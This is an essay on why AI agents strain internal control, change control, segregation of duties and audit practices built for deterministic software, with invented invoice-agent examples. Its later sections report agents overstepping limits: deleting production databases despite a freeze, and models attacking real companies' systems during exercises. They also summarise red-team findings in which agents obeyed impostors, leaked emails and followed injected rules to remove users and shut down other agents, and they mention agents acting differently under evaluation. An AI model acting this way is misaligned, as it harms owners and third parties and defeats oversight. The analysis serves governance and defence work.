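# How AI agents strain governance, accountability and authority rules built for conventional software

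## How organisations control ordinary software, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools to reach a goal someone has given it. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and run office workflows, and an agent with the right access can update a customer database or make a payment. Organisations already have rules for such work. Before a company makes a payment or starts using a new version of a program, certain people must approve it and others must check it. Someone must also be able to reconstruct later what was done. Koumpan and Dimpi (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations*, observe that organisations designed such rules for human actors and deterministic software. How well each rule works for agents depends on the assumptions behind it.

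### Internal control and deterministic software

Accountants call the whole arrangement internal control. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes the control standards they must follow. Its current *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) defines internal control as a process that an organisation's overseers, managers and other staff use to obtain reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives of effective operations, reliable reporting and compliance with the law. The assurance is never absolute, because people make mistakes, managers override controls and colleagues collude. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, uses a narrower definition for financial reporting. Under its *AS 2201*, a company's controls should keep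 its records accurate, let money in and out only as management has authorised, and prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised use of its assets.

GAO adapted its standards from a framework by COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing associations. The framework divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) keeps all of these and fits new practices to them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) lists "autonomous task execution" among the uses the COSO publication covers.

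Deterministic software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. The state is everything the program has stored or can look up, such as a price list, yesterday's balance or the date. An invocation, such as a click, a call from another program or a scheduled time, starts the program, and the code determines every step after that. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes this as the model software engineers have worked under for decades, in which they set out explicit paths from inputs to outputs in advance. A deterministic program can be wrong, but it will be wrong in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so a tester who finds the fault can reproduce it.

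### Four practices and what they rely on

An approval chain is the sequence of people who must agree before an action or a release goes ahead. GAO treats authorisation as the main way to ensure that only valid transactions begin. Managers authorise transactions by signing or by giving a person's login the power to approve, and they may require several levels of approval for riskier transactions. A computer can approve low-risk transactions by applying rules that managers set earlier, so the human decision is made when the rules are set. Approval always comes before the action, and it is useful because the payment will match the payee and amount on the form, and a program that passed its tests will run the same code the next day.

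Change control exists to keep that last condition true. It is the process by which people request, assess, approve, test and record a change to a working system. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the steps listed in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. An organisation decides which types of change need control, reviews each proposal, including its security and privacy effects, approves or rejects it, documents the decision, makes the change, and keeps the record. A standing committee, often called a change advisory board, may do the reviewing. According to the explanatory text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, change control covers upgrades, configuration settings and operating procedures as well as code, and unauthorised changes as well as planned ones. The process relies on the assumption that a program's response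 to a given input changes only when someone changes the program or something it depends on, so test results remain valid until the next change.

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one party can both commit and hide an error or fraud. For a payment, GAO separates authorising the transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money. For software, it suggests separating the people who design, test and install a system. The Clark–Wilson model of 1987 turned the same idea into formal rules for commercial computer systems. Segregation of duties depends on the parties being independent, and GAO concedes that two employees who collude can defeat it. GAO asks less of the software, requiring only that each login be limited to the functions its owner's job requires and that a program working between two people carry out only its own step.

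In an audit, someone who ideally has no responsibility for the work examines whether the other controls exist and operate. This requires an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened, who did it and on what authority. Auditors often begin with what PCAOB calls a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin, through the company's systems, to the financial records. They then test individual controls. PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is asking staff, which is never enough on its own, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again and comparing results.

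Determinism saves auditors a great deal of work. The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one, provided that the general controls over the company's computer systems are effective. It also permits a method called benchmarking, in which an auditor who tested an automated control in an earlier year may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. To do so, the auditor must continue to test the controls over program changes, access and computer operations and find them effective, and must verify that the automated control itself has not changed. An unchanged control can still fail because of its data. A program that calculates interest needs a sound table of rates, and a control written for a file of only positive amounts stops working once credits appear in it. After some time the auditor must test the control again and set a new baseline. Benchmarking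 depends on change control because the auditor can't rely on an earlier test without reliable evidence that the program is the same.

### A scheduled payment job, from request to audit

A hypothetical payment job shows how the four practices work together. Its checks are all types that GAO gives as examples: data validation, automated approvals, unique invoice numbers, reconciliation, logs and reviews after payment.

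A company wants a program that pays its suppliers at six o'clock every weekday evening. The finance manager writes down the rules. The job may pay an invoice if the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice number has not appeared before, the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record, and payment is due. It approves payments of up to £10,000 automatically and holds invoices for larger amounts for a manager. The change board accepts the request and a developer writes the code.

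A tester who wrote none of the code then writes down the result expected for each of several awkward cases and runs them: a duplicate invoice, an invoice with no purchase order, one for £10,001, one from an unknown supplier. The finance manager reads the results and signs for the tested version. An operations engineer, who cannot edit the code, installs that version. The job runs under its own account, which can read the supplier file and create payment instructions but cannot alter a supplier's bank details. When a supplier changes banks, a clerk phones the supplier on a number already in the file, and a second clerk confirms the new entry.

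One Tuesday the job starts on schedule and reaches an invoice for £3,150, which passes every check. The job adds the payment to that evening's file and logs the time, the invoice number, the result of each check and the version of the program. A treasury officer releases the file to the bank. The next morning, an employee who was not involved in the payment compares the bank statement with the ledger. Later in the month, a reviewer draws a sample of payments and checks each against its paperwork.

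In the spring, the auditor picks the £3,150 invoice and traces it from purchase order to ledger. To test the matching rule, the auditor runs the same documents through it again and gets the same answer. Testing the £10,000 limit takes only one payment above it and one below. The following year, the auditor examines the change records and access controls, confirms that the installed version is still the one from the baseline, and does not retest the matching rule. If the company had raised the limit to £15,000 in the meantime, that change would have had its own request, test, signature and record, and the auditor would have checked the limit again.

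### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes government guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and instead describes an agent by its parts.

The core of an AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, which interprets input and works out what to do. Instructions in ordinary language tell it its role, what it can do and what it must not do. Memory holds information from earlier in the task, previous sessions or outside sources. A simple chatbot may have all three, but an agent can also plan, meaning the model produces a series of steps towards the goal. It also has tools, which are functions that let it act on other systems, for example by searching files, writing to a database, running code or sending a payment.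 Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol standardise how agents connect to tools, and others such as the Agent2Agent Protocol standardise how agents exchange messages with each other. For safety, IMDA adds controls (access limits, automatic checks known as guardrails, and human approvals) and logging.

The parts work in a loop. The agent observes something, reasons about it, acts, observes the result and goes round again. Alenezi writes the choice of an action as

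$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$: the goal, what it has read so far and whatever it has retrieved from memory. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action in that state, and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. The symbol $\sim$ means that the action is drawn from these probabilities, whereas in deterministic software the state would determine the action. The result comes back as an observation, such as the text of an email or an error message from a database. The old state, the action and the observation together make up the next state, from which the agent draws its next action. Koumpan and Dimpi describe this contrast in office automation, where older tools followed an explicitly programmed sequence, but an agent given the same input twice may reason differently and choose different actions.

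The loop may be only part of the system. IMDA notes that most agents in companies are hybrids, which combine deterministic rules with some freedom for the model, and the tools are often ordinary programs. An agent that pays an invoice may call the same payment code as a scheduled job, but the agent chooses whether and when to call it, and with what details.

Agents can also work in groups. They may work in sequence, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input. A supervising agent may instead call specialist agents as if they were tools, or a "swarm" of agents may work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. One advantage of using several agents is that the organisation can give each one only the tools for its own part of the job.

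### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents built from the same parts can differ enormously in what they can do and in how much they decide, and IMDA treats these separately. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, can affect nothing outside it. One with access to internal systems may only read a database or may also write to it, and one with external access can reach other organisations' services. Computer-use agents have the widest action-space because they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, and so can do more or less anything a person at the same machine could.

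Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself which steps to take. It depends partly on the instructions, since a detailed operating procedure leaves the agent fewer choices than an instruction to use its own judgement. It also depends on how closely people are involved, which can range from reviewing every action to checking the record afterwards.

An agent's freedom to plan its work and the actions it can take vary independently. A research agent may choose its own steps but only be able to read one folder, while an agent that follows a fixed procedure may be able to move money. An organisation can therefore reduce risk either by removing a tool or by prescribing the steps.

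IMDA gives "authority" as another word for action-space, which blurs the distinction between permission and authority that auditors care about. Permission is what a computer system lets an account do, while authority is what the organisation has entitled a person or an agent to do for a given purpose. For example, a clerk's login may open every supplier's record even though the clerk's job covers only suppliers in one region.

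### An agent that clears invoices

In this invented example, the company with the payment job also gives its accounts staff an agent. The agent's tools let it search the shared mailbox; read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records; read and edit the supplier file; and schedule payments of up to £10,000. Its instructions describe its role in a paragraph but don't set out a procedure. It logs every action, but nobody has to approve them individually.

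One morning an accounts assistant types "clear the overdue invoices". That message is the invocation. The agent then takes these steps:

1. It lists the overdue invoices and opens one from Marlow Packaging for £8,400. The bank returned an earlier payment because Marlow's account had closed.
2. It searches the mailbox and reads an email, under Marlow's name, that gives the number of a new account.
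3. It replaces the bank details in the supplier file with the ones in the email.
4. It matches the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, and the three agree.
5. It schedules a payment of £8,400 to the new account for that evening.

It then reports to the assistant that it has dealt with the invoice. The five steps, with their inputs and outputs, are the agent's execution path for this run. Another run from the same message might match the documents first, search the mailbox for Marlow's older emails before opening the supplier file, or leave the invoice and ask the assistant what to do. Every step was within the agent's action-space, and its autonomy was high because the assistant specified only the result and the agent chose the steps. The assistant did not mention bank details, and the example leaves open whether Marlow sent the email.

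## The claim that agents break existing governance, premise by premise

The finance manager in the payment example approved a program whose steps were all fixed in advance, but nobody could have approved the invoice agent's five steps beforehand, because the agent chose them after the assistant typed the request. Some writers conclude from cases like this that agents break the controls organisations already have. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, an article for IBM, which sells identity software, writes that "agency changes everything about identity, access and accountability". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue more carefully that an organisation can't fully govern an agent at design time, because the agent chooses its steps as it runs.

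Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Organisations approve software on the strength of behaviour they examined before use.
2. Each run of the software has a known start and a bounded effect.
3. A reviewer or an access check can tell whether an action is allowable by looking at that action alone.
4. AI agents violate all three of these conditions.

Therefore an approval given under the old conditions does not cover what an agent goes on to do.

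The argument can go wrong by misdescribing existing practice or by treating all agents alike when some still meet the old conditions.

### Five properties of agents

Kaptein and colleagues argue that five properties separate agents from the systems that existing controls were built for. Each property makes at least one of the conditions above harder to meet.

| Property | What it means | Condition under pressure |
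|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | The same agent, given the same task, may take different steps on different runs | Examination before use |
| Dynamic tool use | The model decides during the run which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs | Examination before use; judging actions singly |
| Paths of varying length | The number of steps differs from run to run | Bounded effect |
| Self-modification | An agent that can run code may write itself new tools or change its own instructions | Examination before use; bounded effect |
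| Interaction between agents | Agents pass work and information to one another, so two of them can jointly break a rule that neither breaks alone | Judging actions singly |

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose policy engine the paper describes. It calls self-modification an emerging concern, since most agents now in companies cannot run code without restriction. Dynamic tool use and varying length follow from the loop in which an agent works. Researchers can measure how much agents vary in practice.

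### Examination before use

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found low consistency in all 15 models they tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. To score consistency of outcomes, they took the share $p$ of runs in which the agent completed a task, calculated $(2p - 1)^2$, and averaged the results across tasks. A task that the agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1. A task completed half the time scores 0, and one completed in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Setting the temperature to zero did not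 remove the variation, which the researchers attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

Other results suggest that the variation is patterned and that some of it is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the inputs the agents gave those tools. For vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52. Variation in the inputs did not predict failure, because much of it was a differently worded search or another date format. That finding may not carry over to payments, where the inputs include an amount and an account number. Agents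 can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs, found consistent behaviour in 61 pairings of a model with a hard task and scored 52 of them as wrong.

A passed test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for deterministic software. One test of deterministic software shows how it will handle that input until something changes. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row. A tester can still repeat the test often enough to estimate a success rate, and an organisation can refuse to deploy an agent below some minimum, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, but someone then has to decide what error rate to accept.

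Randomness is probably the smaller part of the difficulty. Even a perfectly repeatable invoice agent would still read emails that nobody had foreseen. Two invoices are enough to test the payment job's £10,000 limit because the code compares every amount with the same number. Testing the agent on one email is much weaker evidence of how it will handle the next, which makes the same request in different words. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did better or worse when the researchers merely paraphrased the instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) similarly argues that if compliance shifts with the pressures in an agent's surroundings, a test at one moment is not enough. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with cyber security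 agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If so, even many tests could give a misleading rate.

Yet organisations never relied on prior examination alone. The payment job's reconciliation and monthly sample are checks on completed payments, so they work just as well when an agent pays, although they come too late to stop a payment.

Many agents were also examined only lightly before they were put to use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 such systems. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Among survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people checking the output. In those deployments, assurance comes mostly from the person checking,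 and it is lost if the company later lets the agent act unchecked.

### A known start and a bounded effect

Slocum describes agents as operating continuously "rather than only when triggered", but plenty of older software does the same. Scheduled jobs run unattended, background services wait for months and answer whatever arrives, and trading algorithms place orders when prices move. IMDA notes that software agents are not a new idea, and that researchers had already studied how rival firms' pricing algorithms can settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Organisations therefore have long experience of programs that start without a person and affect one another in unplanned ways. They knew what condition would start such a program and what code would then run.

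Many agents have an equally definite start. One of IMDA's case studies concerns OCBC, a Singapore bank whose private banking subsidiary must document where its clients' wealth came from. Its agents extract figures from tax submissions, company reports and property documents, draft a memo and check it. They run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each performs one narrow task. Staff review the results at set points and make the final decision. A risk officer could tell from the workflow when these agents act and what their output can lead to.

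GenericAgent, a research system, is at the other end. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which the system started work once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave it a task, so it chose one from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. Even here, an auditor could know when the system would start, because someone had written the 30-minute rule. But that rule did not include the purpose of the work, whereas an instruction like "pay the suppliers at six o'clock" includes both the time and the purpose.

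Evidence from 2025 indicates that most working agents are closer to OCBC's. Pan and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed used workflows in which people had set the sequence of tasks, and that 68% of surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. The study is good evidence that companies can keep agents within bounds. It is weaker evidence of how many still do, because the sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and successful deployments, and data collection ended in November 2025.

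Bounded effect is harder to defend. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects incidents in which people had no real chance to intervene, including one in which a Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An ordinary script with the same access could have done that just as fast, but a script's code limits it more tightly than its access does. The account behind the payment job could create a payment to any approved supplier, while the code would create one only for an invoice that passed every check, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading the code. An agent that plans freely has no such limit and might do anything its tools and permissions allow, so the organisation has to treat all of those actions as possible effects of each run.

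This also explains why a single permission check at the start is a poor safeguard for agents, though it is adequate when the software's actions are known in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit outdated permissions later in the run.

### Judging an action on its own

In Kaptein and colleagues' central example, an agent reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they may be a leak.

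To see why an ordinary access check misses it, suppose that the database holds confidential details of pending deals, and that the agent's account has permission both to read it and to send external email. Compare two runs:

- In run A, the agent reads competitors' published prices and emails a report to an outside consultant.
- In run B, the agent reads the deals database and emails a report to the same consultant.

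When the agent asks to send the email, the access check uses the agent's identity and the type of action requested. Both are the same in the two runs, so the check must give the same answer. The company can permit the email and risk the leak in run B, or forbid it and lose the legitimate report in run A. No setting avoids both problems, because the runs differ in an earlier step that the check doesn't take into account.

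A filter that scans the email would help if the report contained something recognisable, such as a social security number, but it could easily miss a paragraph that paraphrases the terms of a deal. A check that records the earlier read can tell the runs apart, so Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take into account the agent's whole sequence of actions so far. Such a rule would also make mistakes, since the agent in run B may have read the database and put none of it in the report. The sequence is a reason to stop and check, and Kaptein and colleagues call it only a potential leak.

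With two agents, the relevant history may be split between them. In another of the paper's examples, a financial institution separates its advisory and trading sides. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then passes a task to the trading agent, whose reply contains related market information. The advisory agent now holds information from both sides, although neither agent violated its own permissions.

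The third premise is false as a general description of existing governance. To reject duplicate invoices, the payment job had to check earlier payments. Segregation of duties depends on knowing who performed the previous step. The premise does describe most access control, including some built for agents. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) reports that the policy engine in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore evaluates each request without using any record of earlier behaviour.

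This gap mattered less in conventional programs because developers fixed the order of the steps. A reviewer could read the code before release and see whether anything from the deals database ever reached an outgoing email, so change control covered the sequence and access control did not have to. When a model chooses the order during the run, the reviewer has no sequence to read in advance, and access control was never designed to check one. The argument therefore holds here, even for an agent that makes few mistakes, as long as the agent has both permissions and is free to combine them. A company can avoid the problem by removing one of the permissions or by setting the order of the steps in advance, as OCBC did, but either change makes the agent less useful.

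### Employees, and the case for ordinary controls

Employees, too, may have access to both a confidential database and an email account. They choose their own steps, misread requests and vary from day to day, and no company tests a clerk's response to every possible email before hiring. Organisations govern them anyway, by limiting what each may do, dividing tasks, supervising and checking afterwards. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has applied the law and economics of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* lists the problems Kolt takes from it: the agent has information that the person it acts for lacks, it has discretion, and its loyalties may conflict. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises managers to treat an agent's introduction "like probation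 for a new hire", starting with human approval and widening the agent's autonomy as it proves reliable.

So unpredictability alone does not defeat governance, but the comparison with staff is less useful as a guide to which controls will work. Supervising staff assumes that a supervisor has time to notice trouble, and IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. Staff also bring judgement that no permission system records. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, whereas an experienced administrator would probably have asked why the person wanted them deleted.

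Classifying agents as software creates a further difficulty. Organisations require less of software than of people, as GAO's standards illustrate, because software carries out only its own step in a process. A company that installs an agent as it would any other program will supervise it like one, even though the agent has as much discretion as a clerk.

Some practitioners think organisations should govern agents by applying familiar controls properly. Palacio, an IT analyst for a Californian county, argues in *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls* that the categories of control used for financial systems can be adapted to agents: restricted access, segregation of duties, logging, limits and human approval. PwC Singapore, in another of IMDA's case studies, handles changes to the model behind its report-drafting agents through standard change management. The Australian Signals Directorate and its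 partners tell organisations to deal with agents within their established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

These sources support keeping the existing categories of control, as COSO does, but they don't show that the current controls in each category are enough. Palacio writes about adapting controls, PwC's agents produce first drafts that specialists must approve, and the Australian guidance says that mechanisms designed for people do not always translate to agents. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that established controls are not enough for other tasks.

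### Controls that fail, cost more or were never applied

"Agents break governance" can mean that a control fails even when an organisation applies it correctly, that the control still works but costs more, or that nobody applied it. An organisation needs a new kind of control only in the first case. In the second it needs a larger budget, and in the third it needs better discipline.

The memoryless access check clearly fails, since it can't distinguish run A from run B however diligently it is applied. Solozobov (2026) claims a much broader failure in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. The paper argues that a deterministic rule engine supplies five of the six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision because of how it is built, while a system of agents fully supplies none. The comparison applies the paper's own scheme to idealised systems, without field data, so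 it identifies where records may be missing but can't establish how often they are.

The difficulty with testing agents is mostly the amount of work it takes. Running each of Rabanser and colleagues' 165 assistant tasks five times means 825 runs per model, before any paraphrasing or simulated faults. Human approval has a similar problem. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. When a control takes too much time or effort, people can abandon it. AWS interviewed 154 executives and found organisations that still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. According to Markovic, some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS has a commercial interest here because it sells the systems such teams want to use, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

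Most of the evidence for the claim that organisations never applied the controls comes from surveys. In Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*, about 80% of respondents' organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Surveys about AI in general found similar gaps. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports that 43% had such a policy, based on a poll of more than 200 professionals. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents but only a few have mature governance frameworks* cites a poll by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which 36.2% had an AI policy and 22% monitored AI use.

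Security vendors publish more alarming numbers, which warrant caution because the vendors sell the remedy. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 91% of organisations in its previous survey used agents, while 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities (the accounts that software uses). Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Reassuring survey answers warrant as much caution. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), commissioned by Token Security, found that most enterprises reported strong visibility of their agents, but it also found widespread unsanctioned AI.

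The surveys all show formal governance lagging behind use, but an organization without an AI policy can still have controls. Only 3% of the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed ranked governance as their top development priority, against 38% for technical performance. Even so, interviewed teams had applied ordinary controls without calling them governance. They had given agents read-only access, confined them to sandboxes, or matched their permissions to the user's.

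Incidents can be more informative than policy counts. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database despite a freeze on changes. Rabanser and colleagues describe the freeze as instructions forbidding the deletion, which evidently left the agent able to carry it out. An account without permission to delete production data would have stopped the agent whatever it decided to do, and organisations were restricting accounts this way long before AI agents.

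## Authority: what an agent can do and what it may do

Replit's coding agent didn't need to delete anything during the freeze, so withholding that permission would not have hindered its work. The invoice agent is harder to restrict. It can't clear invoices without reading the mailbox and scheduling payments, and the company had also let it edit the supplier file. The agent stayed within those permissions, yet it had no authority to send Marlow's £8,400 to the new account.

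The company's rule for new bank details, which requires a phone call to the supplier and a second clerk's confirmation, makes a difference to two of the agent's five steps:

| Step | Did the system permit it? | Did the company authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the overdue invoice | Yes | Yes, as part of the assistant's request |
| Search the mailbox and read the email | Yes | Yes |
| Replace Marlow's bank details | Yes | No, because nobody phoned Marlow and no second clerk confirmed the entry |
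| Match the invoice to the other documents | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule the payment | Yes, as it was below £10,000 | Only to an account that the clerks had confirmed |

The assistant could not have authorised the change of bank details, because no employee may make such a change alone. The change was unauthorised even if Marlow's email was genuine and the company happened to pay the right supplier.

In this case the company could remove the agent's permission to edit bank details, a permission the scheduled payment job never had. It could also make the supplier system refuse any change until it holds a record of the phone call. Other limits on authority depend on facts that no permission system contains. Suppose half of a delivery arrives damaged, and the warehouse manager and the finance manager agree over lunch to withhold payment. The agent still has permission to pay the invoice, and the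 documents still match.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides authority into the data a system may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. It treats access control as dealing only with the data. For example, an agent allowed to read attendance records to prepare a payroll might have no authority to infer from them which employees are ill.

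### Acting as itself or for a user

If the invoice agent ran every night without a request, it would act as itself, under its own account, and its authority would come from the manager who set it up. When the assistant types "clear the overdue invoices", the agent acts for the assistant and should have no more authority than the assistant. IMDA advises organisations to record the capacity in which an agent acts. It also advises, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves.

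A company can easily break that rule by accident. Suppose the assistant may read the supplier file but not edit it, while the agent's own account may do both. If the supplier system checks only the agent's account, the assistant can change any supplier's bank details by asking the agent to do it.

Letting the agent log in as the assistant would close this gap by limiting it to the assistant's permissions, but the logs would then attribute everything the agent did to the assistant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead.

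A request may not make clear how much authority the user is giving the agent. A click on a button records one definite choice, as South points out, but an agent may receive a forwarded email thread with a line of instructions and have to work out how much the user meant to let it do.

### The confused deputy

An agent that edits the supplier file for someone who may only read it is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

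Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The company gave it permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the output file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

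Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to the directory. The compiler then had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some of its programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

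Hardy preferred a different remedy, the capability, which both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not send output there just by knowing its name.

### How prompt injection recreates the problem

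A stranger can't edit the company's supplier file but can send an email to the mailbox the agent reads. If the email contains false bank details, the agent may save them. If it contains an instruction to forward the whole supplier list, the agent may follow it. In both cases the stranger benefits from permissions the company gave only to the agent.

False bank details can fool a human clerk too, which is why the company requires a phone call. An instruction hidden in an invoice would rarely fool one, because clerks know they don't take orders from suppliers. An agent is more vulnerable because its model receives the company's instructions, the assistant's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that instructions and data are therefore "fundamentally indistinguishable" to the agent, and that prompt injection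 is a structural feature of such systems rather than a bug that developers can fix. Even if training makes a model better at ignoring planted instructions, it only lowers the risk and doesn't give the company the certainty of withholding a permission.

Capabilities would only partly solve this. The compiler's code would specify which capability to use each time it wrote to a file. In an agent, the model chooses, and the stranger's email can influence its choice. If the agent has a capability for editing bank details because its task requires it, planted text can still lead the agent to make the wrong edit. But the damage would be limited to what the agent's capabilities for that task allow.

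### Experiments on whom agents obey

Shapira and colleagues tested how agents treat people who have no right to direct them. They invited 20 AI researchers to interact with six agents for two weeks and try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a lasting memory, and access to the chat service Discord and a command line, with no restrictions on its use of tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

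Several agents complied with requests from people who were not their owners. The two Claude agents carried out most of one non-owner's requests to run commands and to list, create and transfer files, although the requests did nothing for the owner. Another agent gave a non-owner who claimed to be short of time a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine. Yet another refused to reveal the social security number in an email but, when asked for the whole email, sent it with the number included.

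The agents' identity checks were also easy to evade. When a non-owner changed their Discord display name to the owner's, one agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused to obey. The non-owner then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the false name, deleted the files containing its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

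One researcher used a slower form of prompt injection. The researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a set of rules and save a link to the document in its memory, then kept editing the document. The new rules led the agent to remove people from the Discord server and try to shut down other agents. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being told to.

Other attempts failed. A non-owner asked an agent to correct a bank account number in some stored emails, arguing that the agent must be meant to make such corrections because it shared storage with the mail server. The agent replied that it would use only the email interface provided for it, distinguishing what it could do from what it was entitled to do. But such judgement was unreliable. When one researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied.

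Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes everyone else. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Official-looking language may also help an attacker. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), messages presented as compliance requirements made up 54% of an automated attacker's direct successes.

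The two-week study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The participants were looking for weaknesses, the software was at an early stage, and a cautious company would give its agents much narrower permissions.

### Access mistaken for authority

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

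Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. In effect, it treated its access to the systems as authority to attack them. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, which suggests that a clear statement of scope would have helped.

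Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, was less responsive to signs that the systems were real. Stronger signs made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet.

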